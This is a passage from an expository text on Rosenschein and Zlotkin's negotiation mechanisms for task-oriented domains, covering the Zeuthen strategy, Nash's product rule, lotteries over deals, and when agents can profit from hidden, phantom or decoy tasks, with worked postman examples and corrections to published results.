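Lotteries also solve the problem. Suppose the agents bargain over all-or-nothing deals on the star map, with p in sixteenths. Agent 1's expected utility is 16 − 16p, so lowering its demand by 1 raises its chance of doing the work by 1/16. Both agents open with demands of 6, then drop to 5, 4 and 3, where they offer the same deal, p = 13/16. Agent 1 would gain nothing by staying at 4 while agent 2 drops to 3. They would not yet agree, because agent 2's offer would give agent 1 only 3, and agent 1 would have to concede next because its risk would be lower (1/4 against 1/3).

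Zlotkin and Rosenschein state the general result that, with mixed deals, the Zeuthen strategy is an equilibrium and gives both agents the same utility. The agents need a smallest permitted step, since otherwise they could make ever smaller concessions and never finish. If the permitted probabilities skipped the equal division, the last-step problem would return, though with less at stake.

### Why the product of utilities

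The Zeuthen strategy makes no mention of products, yet it leads to a deal with the largest product of utilities. To see why, take the condition for agent 1 to concede, Risk₁ ≤ Risk₂, and write each risk as 1 minus a fraction:

1 − Utility₁(δ₂)/Utility₁(δ₁) ≤ 1 − Utility₂(δ₁)/Utility₂(δ₂).

Cancelling the 1s and multiplying out gives

Utility₁(δ₁)·Utility₂(δ₁) ≤ Utility₁(δ₂)·Utility₂(δ₂).

The agent whose offer has the smaller product of the two agents' utilities concedes. An agent whose offer has the largest possible product therefore never has to concede to an offer with a smaller product, and the bargaining ends at a deal with the largest product.

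In *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games* (1956), John Harsanyi put Zeuthen's theory into modern utility terms and showed that it leads to the same settlement as John Nash's theory. Bishop recounts this work in *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining* (1964). Harsanyi also derived the rule for conceding from more basic postulates, chiefly that each side maximizes its expected utility.

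Endriss points out that Harsanyi's derivation assumes an agent that accepts the other's offer will certainly get it. But both agents might accept at once and have to toss a coin. Allowing for this changes the largest chance of failure that an agent should tolerate. On the star map, with offers of (4, 2) and (2, 4), this limit falls from 1/2 to 1/3, which is also the probability that each agent stands firm in the random last step. The correction never changes which agent has the lower limit, so the same agent concedes.

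Nash's approach, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), starts from conditions that a fair settlement should meet and does not model the offers at all. Zlotkin and Rosenschein list five:

- Individual rationality: nobody gets less than they would without an agreement.
- Pareto optimality: no other settlement would help one side without hurting the other.
- Symmetry: if the two sides are in the same position, they get the same utility.
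- Independence of units: measuring one side's gains in cents instead of dollars, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the settlement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing options that the two sides would not have chosen doesn't change the settlement.

Nash proved that only one rule meets all five, which is to choose the settlement with the largest product of the two agents' gains over the outcome without agreement. His proof assumes that any mixture of two possible settlements is also possible, which isn't true of pure deals. The star map has only four pure deals in the negotiation set, and two of them tie for the largest product. Zlotkin and Rosenschein therefore use the product as a reasonable rule for pure deals and don't claim that Nash's proof covers them.

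A product-maximizing mechanism has a protocol that treats the agents alike and a strategy that is an equilibrium. Agents that use the strategy agree on the deal in the negotiation set with the largest product of utilities, and the mechanism picks at random if several deals tie. Without lotteries, the chosen deal may not have the largest total saving. For example, if the only pure deals in the negotiation set gave utilities of (10, 1) and (4, 4), the mechanism would choose the second because its product is 16 rather than 10, even though its total saving is 8 rather than 11.

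Zlotkin and Rosenschein's theorems about lying apply to every mechanism in this class, whichever of them the agents use. Their 1996 article includes the concession protocol in the class for every type of deal. This is wrong for pure deals, because the plain Zeuthen strategy is not an equilibrium and the extended one sometimes ends in failure. The mistake does not affect the theorems, because the one-step protocol does belong to the class.

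### Equal shares of a fixed saving

The proofs about lying rely on two facts about subadditive domains, where doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately. Let a and b be the stand-alone costs of agents 1 and 2, and let c, written without brackets, be the cost for one agent to do all the tasks on both lists.

Every mixed deal in the negotiation set has the same total utility, a + b − c. The proof shows that the agents can improve on any deal that saves less. Suppose a mixed deal splits the work into D₁ and D₂ with probability p. By subadditivity, c(D₁) + c(D₂) is at least c. If it is more than c, the split wastes effort, and the agents can replace it with an all-or-nothing deal in which agent 1 does everything with probability

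q = (p·c(D₁) + (1 − p)·c(D₂)) / c.

The number q is a valid probability because neither part costs more than the whole. Agent 1's expected cost under the new deal is q·c, the same as before. The two agents' expected costs now add up to c, and they used to add up to more, so agent 2's must have fallen. The original deal was therefore not Pareto optimal and was not in the negotiation set. The expected costs of every mixed deal in the set must add up to exactly c, so the total utility is a + b − c.

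The same replacement works when splitting the work costs nothing extra, except that agent 2's cost then stays the same too. So for any mixed deal in the negotiation set, there is an all-or-nothing deal that gives both agents the same utilities. Deals that share out the work stay in the negotiation set only if splitting it costs nothing extra. That is true on the star map, but on the road with the junction the separate trips cost 24 and the single trip costs 14, so the only mixed deals left in the set are all-or-nothing ones.

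A product-maximizing mechanism then gives each agent half of the saving. Call the total S. If agent 1 gets u, agent 2 gets S − u, and the product is

u(S − u) = S²/4 − (u − S/2)²,

which is largest when u = S/2. The choice of the product hardly matters here. The possible outcomes form a straight line that runs from the whole saving for agent 1 to the whole saving for agent 2, so any efficient rule that treats the two ends alike will choose the middle.

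The second fact is the probability in the all-or-nothing deal. If agent 1 does everything with probability p, its utility is a − pc. Setting this equal to (a + b − c)/2 gives

p = (c + a − b) / (2c).

On the star map, a = 16, b = 6 and c = 16, so p = 26/32 = 13/16. On the road with the junction, a = b = 12, so p = 1/2. Agents with equal stand-alone costs toss a fair coin. Otherwise, the agent with the higher stand-alone cost is more likely to do the work. p always lies between 0 and 1 because neither a nor b can exceed c.

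Subadditivity is essential. If the drivers who don't have to return have a warehouse 1 unit away on each side, and each has a container for a different warehouse, then a = b = 1 and c = 3, so a + b − c is −1. Tossing a fair coin to choose who makes both deliveries would leave each driver with an expected cost of 1.5 for a job it could do alone for 1, so the drivers should do their own deliveries.

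### When the lottery goes badly

An obvious objection to the all-or-nothing deal is that one agent ends up doing everything. On the star map, agent 2 has a 3/16 chance of having to make the full round of 16 units when its own letters required only 6, which would give it a utility of −10. The deal is individually rational when the agents accept it, but after the lottery an agent may be worse off than if it had refused.

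Three agreements on the star map give each agent an expected utility of 3 but carry different risks.

| Agreement | Agent 1's possible utilities | Agent 2's possible utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 does everything with probability 13/16 | 0 or 16 | 6 or −10 |
| ({x, y}, {w}) with probability 11/12, otherwise they swap | 2 or 14 | 4 or −8 |
| Coin toss between ({x, y}, {w}) and ({x, w}, {y}) | 2 or 4 | 4 or 2 |

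The model's agents maximize expected utility, so they have no preference among these deals. An agent that dislikes risk would prefer the coin toss. Suppose agent 2 gives a loss three times the weight of an equal gain. The all-or-nothing deal is then worth (13 × 6 − 3 × 30)/16 = −0.75 to it, and it would rather deliver its own letters. The coin toss can't leave either agent worse off than working alone, but it isn't a mixed deal as defined, so agents restricted to mixed deals can't propose it. On the road with the junction, no less risky agreement is available, because only a single trip saves anything and whichever agent makes it loses 2.

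Agents that meet often could replace the lottery with a rota. If the same letters arrived every morning, agent 1 could do the round on 13 days out of 16 and agent 2 on the other 3, with the same average costs and much less uncertainty. But a rota requires promises about future meetings, and the model covers each negotiation in isolation.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein noted in 1989 that time raises a separate difficulty. A deal that shares out the letters may finish sooner than one in which a single agent delivers them all. If an agent can go home as soon as it has done its part, its time depends only on how far it walks, and the negotiation set stays the same. If both agents have to wait at the post office until someone has delivered the last letter, the set can change completely. On the star map, agent 2's own round is 6 units long, but every deal requires someone to make the 10-unit trip to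 x. If agent 2 had to wait for that trip and cared only about time, it would refuse every deal.

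## Hidden, phantom and decoy tasks

In 1989 Zlotkin and Rosenschein gave the name "-1 phase" to the round before bargaining in which both agents simultaneously announce their task lists. The mechanism then finds the deal with the largest product of apparent utilities, which are calculated from the declared tasks. Each agent's actual utility from the deal depends on its true tasks.

Simultaneous announcements make lying harder, because an agent that announced second could fit its lie to the other's list. Under bargaining rules with no announcement, an agent can still lie by making and refusing offers as though it had a different list. The 1996 article treats this as the same lie as announcing that list.

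A safe lie is one that the other agent cannot discover in time, so it must stay hidden when the agents exchange letters at the post office. If the deal gives one of the liar's declared tasks to the other agent, that agent will ask for the letter.

| Lie | What the agent does | What happens if the other agent asks for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden task | leaves a real task off its list and does it privately | it can't ask, because it doesn't know about the task |
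| Phantom task | declares a task that does not exist | the liar has nothing to hand over, and the lie comes out |
| Decoy task | declares a task that does not exist but that it can create | the liar creates the task and hands it over |

Zlotkin and Rosenschein note that decoys are easier to produce in some domains than in others. A postman can write a letter on the spot, and an agent with access to a database can request a query it doesn't need, but a parent in a carpool can't produce an extra child.

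### Hiding a letter on a ring road

The 1989 example of a hidden task uses a ring road with eight places, 1 unit apart, one of which is the post office. Agent 2 has a letter for place e, on the far side of the ring, and must walk 8 units whether it completes the circle or turns back. Agent 1 has letters for b, 1 unit from the post office, and f, 3 units away in the other direction, so it must also walk 8 units.

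One trip round the ring delivers all three letters. If both agents are honest and negotiate over pure deals, the negotiation set contains only the two deals in which one agent makes the whole trip. A coin toss decides between them, so each agent has an expected utility of 4.

Now suppose that agent 1 hides the letter for b. It appears to have only the letter for f, with a stand-alone cost of 6. It would seem to lose 2 by going all the way round, so agent 2 can't ask it to do so. Agent 2 has to go to e in any case and passes f if it completes the circle. The only deal left in the negotiation set gives agent 2 both declared letters. Agent 1 secretly delivers the letter to b and returns, which takes 2 units, so its utility is 8 − 2 = 6.

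Agent 2 gets 0, so it would do just as well by refusing. The lie also wastes effort, because agent 2 could have delivered the letter for b on its way round. The two agents walk 10 units in total instead of 8.

Agent 1's utility of 4 from telling the truth depends on the coin toss. Without it, honest agents using the extended Zeuthen strategy would never reach agreement here, just as when each has one letter for the same address, so the lie would raise agent 1's utility from 0 to 6.

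Agent 1 also has to know where agent 2 is going. If agent 2's letter were for g, which is 2 units from the post office on the same side as f, honesty would lead to a deal in which agent 1 visits f and g, agent 2 visits b, and each has a utility of 2. If agent 1 hid the letter for b, the only deal in the negotiation set would send agent 1 to f and g, and it would still have to visit b itself. It would walk 8 units, the same as it would alone, so its utility would be 0. If e and g are the only possible destinations for agent 2's letter, hiding the letter for b is worthwhile only when e is more likely than g.

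### What a hidden task costs the liar

With mixed deals, the same lie leaves agent 1 worse off. Honest agents again get a utility of 4 each. If agent 1 hides the letter for b, the declared stand-alone costs are 6 and 8 and the combined cost is 8, so the apparent saving is 6 and each agent has an apparent utility of 3. By the formula for all-or-nothing deals, agent 1 makes the whole trip with probability (8 + 6 − 8)/16 = 3/8. If it makes the trip, it delivers the hidden letter on the way. Otherwise it makes a private trip to b at a cost of 2. Its expected cost is 3/8 × 8 + 5/8 × 2 = 4.25, so its actual utility is 3.75.

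Any hidden task has the same three effects on an agent's accounts:

actual utility = apparent utility + reduction in declared stand-alone cost − expected cost of doing the hidden task privately.

For the ring road with mixed deals, this gives 3 + 2 − 1.25 = 3.75. With pure deals it gives 6 + 2 − 2 = 6. Hiding a task usually lowers the agent's apparent utility, so the agent must make up the difference in the other two terms. The liar does best when the deal sends it to the hidden address anyway, because the private delivery then requires no extra travel.

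That happens in an example from the 1996 article, on a star map with the post office at the centre. The round trip is 2 to house b and 4 to house e, and both agents have letters for both houses. The table shows each pure deal that divides the two houses, with the utilities if both agents are honest and the apparent utilities if agent 1 hides its letter for b.

| Agent 1 visits | Agent 2 visits | Honest utilities | Apparent utilities after the lie |
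|---|---|---|---|
| b | e | 4, 2 | 2, 2 |
| e | b | 2, 4 | 0, 4 |
| b, e | nothing | 0, 6 | −2, 6 |
| nothing | b, e | 6, 0 | 4, 0 |

With honest declarations, the first two deals tie, each with a product of 8, and a coin toss gives each agent an expected utility of 3. After the lie, only the first deal has a positive product. Agent 1 appears to have only a letter for e, so it seems to gain nothing by going there, and the mechanism sends it to b instead. It delivers its hidden letter together with agent 2's and gets 4. The agents still save 6 in total, but agent 2's share falls from an expected 3 to 2. Agent 2 cannot discover the lie, since it sees agent 1 do what the deal required.

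### Hiding under a lottery

Lotteries do not always remove the motive to hide tasks, although the ring road might suggest that they do. In 1989 Zlotkin and Rosenschein considered only hidden and phantom letters, and proved that no safe lie is profitable when agents with mixed deals always settle on the all-or-nothing one. They conjectured that the same was true whichever mixed deal the agents chose, but their conclusion did not mention that the proof covered only the all-or-nothing deal. Their later article *The case of the lying postman* (1993) disproved the conjecture by showing that hiding letters can be profitable under mixed deals.

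The 1996 article gives an example with six houses, a to f, on a star map where a round trip to any house costs 2. Agent 1 has letters for every house but b, and agent 2 has letters for every house but f. Each has a stand-alone cost of 10, and visiting all six houses costs 12, so if both agents are honest, they save 8 in total and get 4 each.

Agent 1 hides its letter for a. Agent 2 still has a letter for a, so the combined cost stays at 12, but agent 1's declared stand-alone cost drops to 8. Each agent now has an apparent utility of 3. One mixed deal with these utilities splits the houses into {a, f} and {b, c, d, e} and assigns agent 1 the first part with probability 3/4. If agent 1 gets the first part, its cost is 4 and it delivers the hidden letter on the same trip. Otherwise its cost is 8 for the four houses plus 2 for a private trip to a. Its expected cost is 5.5 and its actual utility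 is 4.5.

With an all-or-nothing deal, agent 1 would do everything with probability 5/12 and get an actual utility of 3 5/6, less than it gets by being honest. Zlotkin and Rosenschein average the two figures and conclude that the liar's expected utility is 4 1/6 even if the mechanism sometimes chooses the all-or-nothing deal.

But other deals also give both agents an apparent utility of 3. Any division of the houses into two parts, except three and three, does so for some choice of probability. Agent 1's actual utility is 3 plus twice the probability that the deal sends it to a, so it gains by lying only if that probability is more than half.

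| Size of the part that contains a | Number of such deals | Probability that agent 1 visits a under the deal | Agent 1's actual utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 house | 1 | 5/8 | 4.25 |
| 2 houses | 5 | 3/4 | 4.5 |
| 4 houses | 10 | 1/4 | 3.5 |
| 5 houses | 5 | 3/8 | 3.75 |
| 6 houses (all-or-nothing) | 1 | 5/12 | 3 5/6 |

The article's definition of a product-maximizing mechanism requires it to choose among tied deals with equal probability. Agent 1's average utility over these 22 deals is 3 5/6, so the lie in the published example isn't beneficial under that definition.

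Lying does benefit agent 1 under the one-step protocol, where each agent proposes a deal and a coin toss settles ties. Agent 1 can propose one of the deals worth 4.5 to it, and agent 2 is indifferent among the 22 deals. If agent 2 proposes the all-or-nothing deal, or picks one of the 22 at random, agent 1 expects 4 1/6. Even if agent 2 proposes one of the deals that are worst for agent 1, agent 1 expects 4, the same as if it had told the truth.

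The two-letter star is a sounder example. With mixed deals, honest agents get a utility of 3 each. If agent 1 hides its letter for b, only two mixed deals give both agents the apparent utility of 2 that the mechanism aims for. One sends agent 1 to b and agent 2 to e with certainty, which gives agent 1 an actual utility of 4. The other is the all-or-nothing deal, in which agent 1 visits both houses with probability 1/3 and otherwise must still visit b to deliver the hidden letter. Its expected cost is 1/3 × 6 + 2/3 × 2 = 10/3, so its actual utility is 8/3. If the two deals are equally likely, agent 1's expected utility is 10/3, which is more than the 3 it gets by being honest. The claim that hiding a letter can benefit an agent under mixed deals is therefore correct, even on a star map, where the costs are modular.

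### Phantom letters

Hiding a task makes an agent appear to have less to gain from a deal. Inventing a task makes it appear to have more to gain, which should weaken its position because the other agent can ask it to do more of the work. But an invented task can also commit the lying agent to going in a direction that suits it.

In the 1996 example, roads run in different directions from the post office to house a, 2 units away, and house b, 1 unit away. Both agents have letters for both houses, so each has a stand-alone cost of 6. The sensible arrangement is for one to go to a and the other to b, which gives the first a utility of 2 and the second a utility of 4. Both would prefer b, and a coin toss gives each an expected utility of 3.

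Agent 1 declares an additional letter for c, which is 3 units beyond b on the same road, so its stand-alone cost appears to be 12. A trip to c costs 8, more than agent 2's entire round, so agent 2 will not go there. Agent 1 must therefore take c, and it can deliver to b on the way. The mechanism chooses the deal that sends agent 1 to b and c and agent 2 to a, with apparent utilities of 4 and 2. Agent 1 walks only to b and back, travelling 2 units instead of 6, so its actual utility is also 4.

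Agent 2 can check that agent 1 delivered the letter it took on agent 2's behalf, but the letter for c was supposedly agent 1's own. As far as agent 2 knows, agent 1 went on to c after b. The lie is safe because the deal never requires agent 1 to hand over the letter for c.

The lie is safe only if agent 2's round is short enough for it to refuse the trip to c, and profitable only if agent 2 has a letter for a. If agent 2 had only a letter for b, honest agents would choose between two deals: agent 1 visits both houses, or each agent visits one and agent 2 goes to b. The product of the agents' utilities is 0 in both deals, and agent 1's expected utility would be 1. With the phantom letter, the only deal in the negotiation set would have agent 1 make all the deliveries, giving it a utility of 0.

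An all-or-nothing deal can expose the phantom letter, because the agent that loses the lottery has to deliver every declared letter. If agent 2 loses, it will ask agent 1 for the letter for c, and agent 1 will not have one. The declared costs are 12 and 6 and the combined cost is 12, so agent 2 loses with probability 1/4.

An honest agent always faces some chance of having to do everything, provided that its own tasks cost something. Let a be the liar's declared stand-alone cost, b the other agent's stand-alone cost and c the combined cost. The honest agent then does all the work with probability

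(c + b − a)/(2c),

which is at least b/(2c) because a cannot exceed c. With a severe enough penalty, the phantom is therefore a bad bet. On this map the liar would lose without any penalty. It has to do the whole round with probability 3/4, which costs 6 because it can skip c, so its expected cost is 4.5. Even if agent 2 did not object to the missing letter, agent 1 would have a utility of 1.5 instead of 3.

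### Decoy letters

The lottery poses no risk to an agent that can create the letter on demand. Zlotkin and Rosenschein show that lying about such a letter can also be profitable, using the eight-place map whose three routes from the post office to d have lengths of 2 (through h), 3 (through b and c) and 4 (through g, f and e).

Agent 1 has letters for d, e, f and g. Its shortest round trip goes out by the long route and back through h, and costs 6. Agent 2 has letters for b and c, and delivering them costs 4. A single trip out by the long route and back through c and b delivers all the letters at a cost of 7. Together the agents save 6 + 4 − 7 = 3, which they split equally, so each has a utility of 1.5. Under the all-or-nothing deal, agent 1 makes the trip with probability 9/14.

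Agent 1 now declares a letter for h. This adds nothing to its stand-alone cost, because the agent passes h on its way home. But a trip that serves everyone doesn't pass h, so the combined cost appears to rise from 7 to 9. The apparent saving is only 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, and each agent's apparent utility is 0.5.

| | Honest | With a decoy for h |
|---|---|---|
| Declared stand-alone costs | 6, 4 | 6, 4 |
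| Declared combined cost | 7 | 9 |
| Probability that agent 1 does everything | 9/14 | 11/18 |
| Agent 1's actual expected cost | 4.5 | 11/18 × 7 ≈ 4.28 |
| Agent 1's actual utility | 1.5 | 1.72 |
| Agent 2's actual utility | 1.5 | 0.5 |

If agent 1 loses the draw, it skips h and walks 7 units. If agent 2 loses, agent 1 writes a letter to whoever lives at h and gives it to agent 2, who walks the full 9 units. The lie gains agent 1 about 0.22 units and leaves agent 2 one unit worse off, because agent 2 sometimes makes an unnecessary detour.

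An agent that couldn't produce the letter would be exposed with probability 7/18, the chance that agent 2 has to make the deliveries. If the rest of the deal still stood, a fine worth more than 4/7 of a unit of walking would make this phantom unprofitable, so the penalty would not have to be infinite. No fine would deter the decoy, because it is never discovered.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein infer that decoys can also benefit a lying agent when the agents may choose any mixed deal, because the all-or-nothing deal is always one of the candidates. That doesn't follow on this map. The separate trip to h is 2 units long and the trip to all the other houses is 7, which add up to the same 9, so the agents can also agree on a lottery between those two parts. Agent 1 would take h with probability 0.3, walking nothing, and everything else with probability 0.7, walking 7 units, for an actual utility of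 1.1. If the mechanism chose between this lottery and the all-or-nothing deal with equal probability, agent 1 would average about 1.41 and would have done better to be honest.

Moving h closer to d, to 1.5 units from the post office and 0.5 from d, restores the result. The decoy still adds nothing to agent 1's round, but it raises the combined cost by only 1, to 8, since the agent doing everything can make a short detour from d. Going to h separately would cost 3, so splitting the work wastes effort and only the all-or-nothing deal remains. Agent 1 does everything with probability 10/16, so its expected cost is 4.375 and its utility is 1.625, which is still more than 1.5.

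### A decoy lie that needs little information

The liar on the ring road needed to know which letter the other agent had, but some decoys require much less knowledge. According to Zlotkin and Rosenschein, an agent negotiating over all-or-nothing deals in a subadditive domain needs to know only that its own stand-alone cost is higher than the other agent's. It can then add decoys along its own route, which may help it and will never hurt it. They call this a "default" lie.

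The reason lies in the formula for the probability that agent 1 does everything. With stand-alone costs a and b and combined cost c, it can be written as

p = 1/2 + (a − b)/(2c).

The last term is the extra risk for the agent with the larger stand-alone cost, and it shrinks as the combined cost rises. If a is larger than b, agent 1 wants the combined cost to look as high as possible, as long as its own cost a doesn't change.

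Decoys at places that agent 1 passes anyway leave a as it was. They can't lower the combined cost, because adding tasks never does. Call the new combined cost c*. Agent 1 doesn't have to deliver its own decoys, so its real cost if it loses the draw is still c, but the probability that it loses has fallen or stayed the same. Its utility increases by

(a − b)/2 × (1 − c/c*).

On the map with three routes, this is 1 × (1 − 7/9) = 2/9, or about 0.22. If a shortest trip that serves both agents already passes the decoy addresses, c* equals c and the lie changes nothing.

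Subadditivity limits how much the liar can get. The declared combined cost can't exceed a + b, and at that limit agent 1 does everything with probability a/(a + b). It then gets a share a/(a + b) of the true saving instead of half. An agent with costs of 6 facing one with costs of 4 can get at most 60% of the saving, which is 1.8 in the example. With the single decoy at h, the agent already gets most of that.

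The lie can hurt if the liar is wrong about which agent has the larger cost. Suppose agent 2 had letters for all of b, c, d, e, f and g, at a cost of 7. The honest deal would give each agent a utility of 3. With a decoy at h, agent 1's probability of doing everything would rise towards one half, from 3/7 to 4/9, and its utility would fall to 2.89. The agent with the smaller cost should therefore not raise the combined cost. If the costs are equal, decoys make no difference to the liar.

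A decoy can also eliminate the declared saving. Suppose three houses are each 1 unit from the post office, and a fourth is 1 unit from each of those three. Agent 1 has letters for the fourth house and one of the nearer ones, which takes a trip of 4 units. Agent 2 has a letter for another of the nearer houses, which takes a trip of 2 units. One trip of 4 units would serve them all, so honest agents would save 1 unit each. Agent 1 can return past the remaining house, so a decoy letter there doesn't lengthen its own trip, but it raises the combined distance to 6 units and reduces the declared saving to 0.

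If agent 2 accepts the deal anyway, agent 1 gets 4/3. But agent 2 has no reason to prefer the deal to delivering its own letter, and if it refuses, agent 1 gets 0. The proof assumes that the agents make the deal even when it appears worthless to both. An agent that knows only that its cost is higher than the other agent's can't tell how close to zero its decoys have brought the saving, so using few decoys would be safer.

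Decoys of this kind need a map with loops. On a tree, the roads that agent 1 uses for its own letters are part of any trip that serves both agents. A decoy beside one of those roads therefore adds nothing to either cost, and a decoy elsewhere adds at least as much to agent 1's declared cost as to the combined cost. *The case of the lying postman* uses the same solution concept for agents that lack each other's information as for fully informed agents, and it shows that decoys never benefit an agent on a tree. According to the article, no combination of the three lies benefits an agent on a tree under all-or-nothing deals either.

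A decoy fails in the forked-road example, where each agent has a letter for a different house and honest agents get 5 each by tossing a coin to decide who delivers both letters. If agent 1 also claims to have a letter for agent 2's house, its declared stand-alone cost rises from 12 to 14, while the combined cost stays at 14. The declared saving rises from 10 to 12, so each agent appears to get 6. But agent 1 now makes the trip with probability 4/7, at an expected cost of 8, so its actual utility is 12 − 8 = 4, while agent 2 does get 6.

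## Where honesty is the best policy

A decoy letter helped the lying agent on the map with three routes and hurt it on the forked road. In 1996, Zlotkin and Rosenschein considered three types each of cost function, deal and lie, 27 combinations in all, to find out when lying can benefit an agent.

| Cost function | Deals allowed | Hidden | Phantom | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | pure | L | L | L |
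| Subadditive | all-or-nothing | T | T/P | L |
| Subadditive | mixed | L | T/P | L |
| Concave | pure | L | L | L |
| Concave | all-or-nothing | T | T | T |
| Concave | mixed | L | T | T |
| Modular | pure | L | T | T |
| Modular | all-or-nothing | T | T | T |
| Modular | mixed | L | T | T |

T means that telling the truth is best because no agent can gain from the lie in question in any encounter in any domain of the class, as long as the other agent is honest and they use a product-maximizing mechanism. T/P means the same if the mechanism punishes an agent whose lie is discovered. L is a much weaker claim, that an agent can gain from the lie in at least one encounter in one domain of the class. Postmen on a tree have subadditive costs, for example, but they never gain from decoys under all-or-nothing deals. Designers should therefore use the rows for the narrowest class that fits their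 domain.

For all-or-nothing deals, an agent can gain by lying in only one of the table's nine cells. In *Consenting Agents*, the text of a 1993 lecture, Rosenschein and Zlotkin imagine companies that know their domain is modular and choose all-or-nothing deals from the table, confident that nobody will gain by building a lying agent.

That confidence depends on classifying the domain correctly. A decoy query can help an agent under all-or-nothing deals, which would be impossible if database queries were concave, as Zlotkin and Rosenschein thought. Take the queries x, y and z from the earlier counterexample, where z adds one operation to x but two operations to x and y together. Agent 1 needs x and agent 2 needs y. Both also need the same one-operation query, and agent 1 needs 20 unrelated queries that take one operation each. The agents' queries take 23 and 3 operations separately and 24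 together, so honest agents get a utility of 1 each. If agent 1 also requests z, which it doesn't need, the declared totals become 24, 3 and 26. Its chance of doing all the work falls from 11/12 to 47/52, and its actual utility rises to about 1.31.

### How eight results fill the table

Zlotkin and Rosenschein established eight cells directly, four by proving that lying does not benefit the agent and four by giving examples where it does. The other 19 follow from these.

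| Cell | Entry | Other cells that follow |
|---|---|---|
| Subadditive, all-or-nothing, hidden | T | the same cell for concave and modular |
| Subadditive, mixed, phantom | T/P | subadditive, all-or-nothing, phantom |
| Concave, mixed, decoy | T | phantoms under mixed deals, and phantoms and decoys under all-or-nothing deals; all four cells again for modular |
| Modular, pure, decoy | T | modular, pure, phantom |
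| Concave, pure, phantom | L | concave, pure, decoy; both cells again for subadditive |
| Subadditive, all-or-nothing, decoy | L | subadditive, mixed, decoy |
| Modular, pure, hidden | L | the same cell for concave and subadditive |
| Modular, mixed, hidden | L | the same cell for concave and subadditive |

Most of these inferences rely on how the classes nest. Every modular domain is concave and every concave domain is subadditive, so a guarantee for a wider class also holds in the narrower ones. An example of a lie that benefits an agent in a narrower class also applies to the wider ones, so a star map where an agent gains by hiding a task in a modular domain shows that the same can happen in a subadditive domain.

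Decoy and phantom lies both declare a task the agent doesn't have, but an agent telling a decoy lie can produce the task if asked. So if a decoy lie never benefits the agent, neither does a phantom lie.

The remaining inferences, from one type of deal to another, need more care. An all-or-nothing deal is one kind of mixed deal, so a proof that covers each mixed deal separately, like the one about decoys in concave domains, also covers all-or-nothing deals. But a lie that helps the liar under all-or-nothing deals might not help when the mechanism can also choose other lotteries. That happened on the published map with three routes, although moving one house produced an example where the lie still helps.

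The T entries in the hidden column all follow from one theorem, which the next section tests: hiding tasks never benefits an agent under all-or-nothing deals in a subadditive domain. The L entries for hiding under mixed deals are sound. The star map with two letters supports them, although the published example with six houses does not. In *Lies in Multiagent Subadditive Task Oriented Domains*, Yagodnick and Rosenschein reproduce the table and extend its proofs to larger groups. They also state a theorem that no lie benefits the liar under mixed deals in a concave domain, which contradicts the L for hiding in their own table. The 1996 version makes this claim only for all-or-nothing deals.

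### Phantoms and the lottery

An all-or-nothing deal can expose an invented task, as with the phantom letter for c. In a subadditive domain, such a deal is always among those tied for the largest product, because every mixed deal in the negotiation set has an all-or-nothing equivalent. A mechanism that chooses at random among the tied deals therefore has some chance of exposing any phantom task. Without subadditivity, an all-or-nothing deal may be wasteful, and the proof fails.

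Most other lotteries could also expose a phantom task, because the honest agent may draw the part that contains it unless the probability is 0 or 1.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein conclude that a severe enough penalty deters phantoms. Under all-or-nothing deals a modest one is enough. Let a and b be the true stand-alone costs of the liar and the other agent, and let c be the true combined cost. Suppose the lie changes the liar's chance of doing everything from p to p*. The liar can skip the phantom, so it saves (p − p*)c on average, and the other agent exposes it with probability 1 − p*. If the rest of the deal still stands, a fine deters the lie when it is at least

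(p − p*)c / (1 − p*).

For honest agents, p = 1/2 + (a − b)/(2c). If a is no larger than b, inventing tasks can't lower this probability, so the lie doesn't benefit the liar even without a fine. If a is larger than b, the liar's declared cost is larger too, so p* is still above 1/2. The expression above gets smaller as p* rises, so it is less than its value at p* = 1/2, which is (2p − 1)c = a − b. A fine equal to the difference between the two stand-alone costs is therefore always enough. On the map with three routes, this fine is 6 − 4 = 2, while the phantom letter required only 4/7.

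The designers may not need a fine. A liar gains nothing if the honest agent can cancel an all-or-nothing deal when the liar fails to hand over a declared task. If the honest agent has drawn all the work, cancelling never leaves it worse off, because its own tasks cost no more than both agents' tasks combined. The liar then has to do its own tasks and gets a utility of 0. If the liar draws the work instead, its cost is at least its stand-alone cost, so its utility is 0 or less.

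The honest agent should choose whether to cancel the deal, because automatic cancellation could help the liar under other lotteries. On the star map with round trips of 10, 4 and 2 to x, y and w, suppose agent 1 has a letter for x and agent 2 has letters for x and y. If both are honest, each gets a utility of 5. Now suppose agent 1 invents a letter for w, and they agree on a lottery in which agent 1 visits x and y with probability 5/12 and otherwise visits only w. If agent 1 draws the trip to x and y, agent 2 asks for the letter for w and discovers that it doesn't exist. Automatic cancellation would let agent 1 visit only x, which would raise its average utility to 5.83. If agent 2 can hold agent 1 to the trip to x and y, agent 1's average utility is 4.17.

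Any penalty for lying requires somebody who can demand the task and somebody who can impose the consequences. The postmen meet the first condition because an agent must collect a letter before it can deliver it. But an agent that finds a letter missing could just accept the shorter walk, so it needs a reason to complain, which the right to cancel provides. There must also be a record of what each agent declared, and an authority that both companies accept. The model already assumes that deals are enforced, but a fine would introduce money payments, which the model otherwise leaves out. A very large fine would also be dangerous for an honest agent that had lost a real letter.

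Penalties work best where agents can't fabricate tasks, as in the carpool. Under that condition, and using their theorem about hiding tasks, Zlotkin and Rosenschein conclude that all-or-nothing deals with a penalty are incentive-compatible in every subadditive domain.

### Decoys when costs are concave

Penalties can't deter decoys, but in a concave domain decoys fail for another reason. Suppose agent 1 adds a set of decoys to its list, which raises its declared stand-alone cost from a to a* and the combined cost from c to c*. Agent 1's own list is part of the combined list, so by concavity the decoys add no more to the combined cost than to agent 1's:

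c* − c ≤ a* − a.

The declared saving, a* + b − c*, is therefore at least as large as the true saving, a + b − c. Under mixed deals, a product-maximizing mechanism gives each agent half of the declared saving, so agent 2's utility does not fall. This is agent 2's actual utility, because the calculation already includes the cost of any decoys it might have to do.

The lie can't increase the agents' real total savings. Suppose the real tasks in the two parts of the deal cost x and y. Whichever agent takes which part, their combined cost is at least x + y, plus the cost of any decoys that agent 2 does. By subadditivity, x + y is at least c, so the agents can't save more than a + b − c in total. Agent 2 gets at least half of that, which leaves agent 1 with at most the half it would have had by telling the truth.

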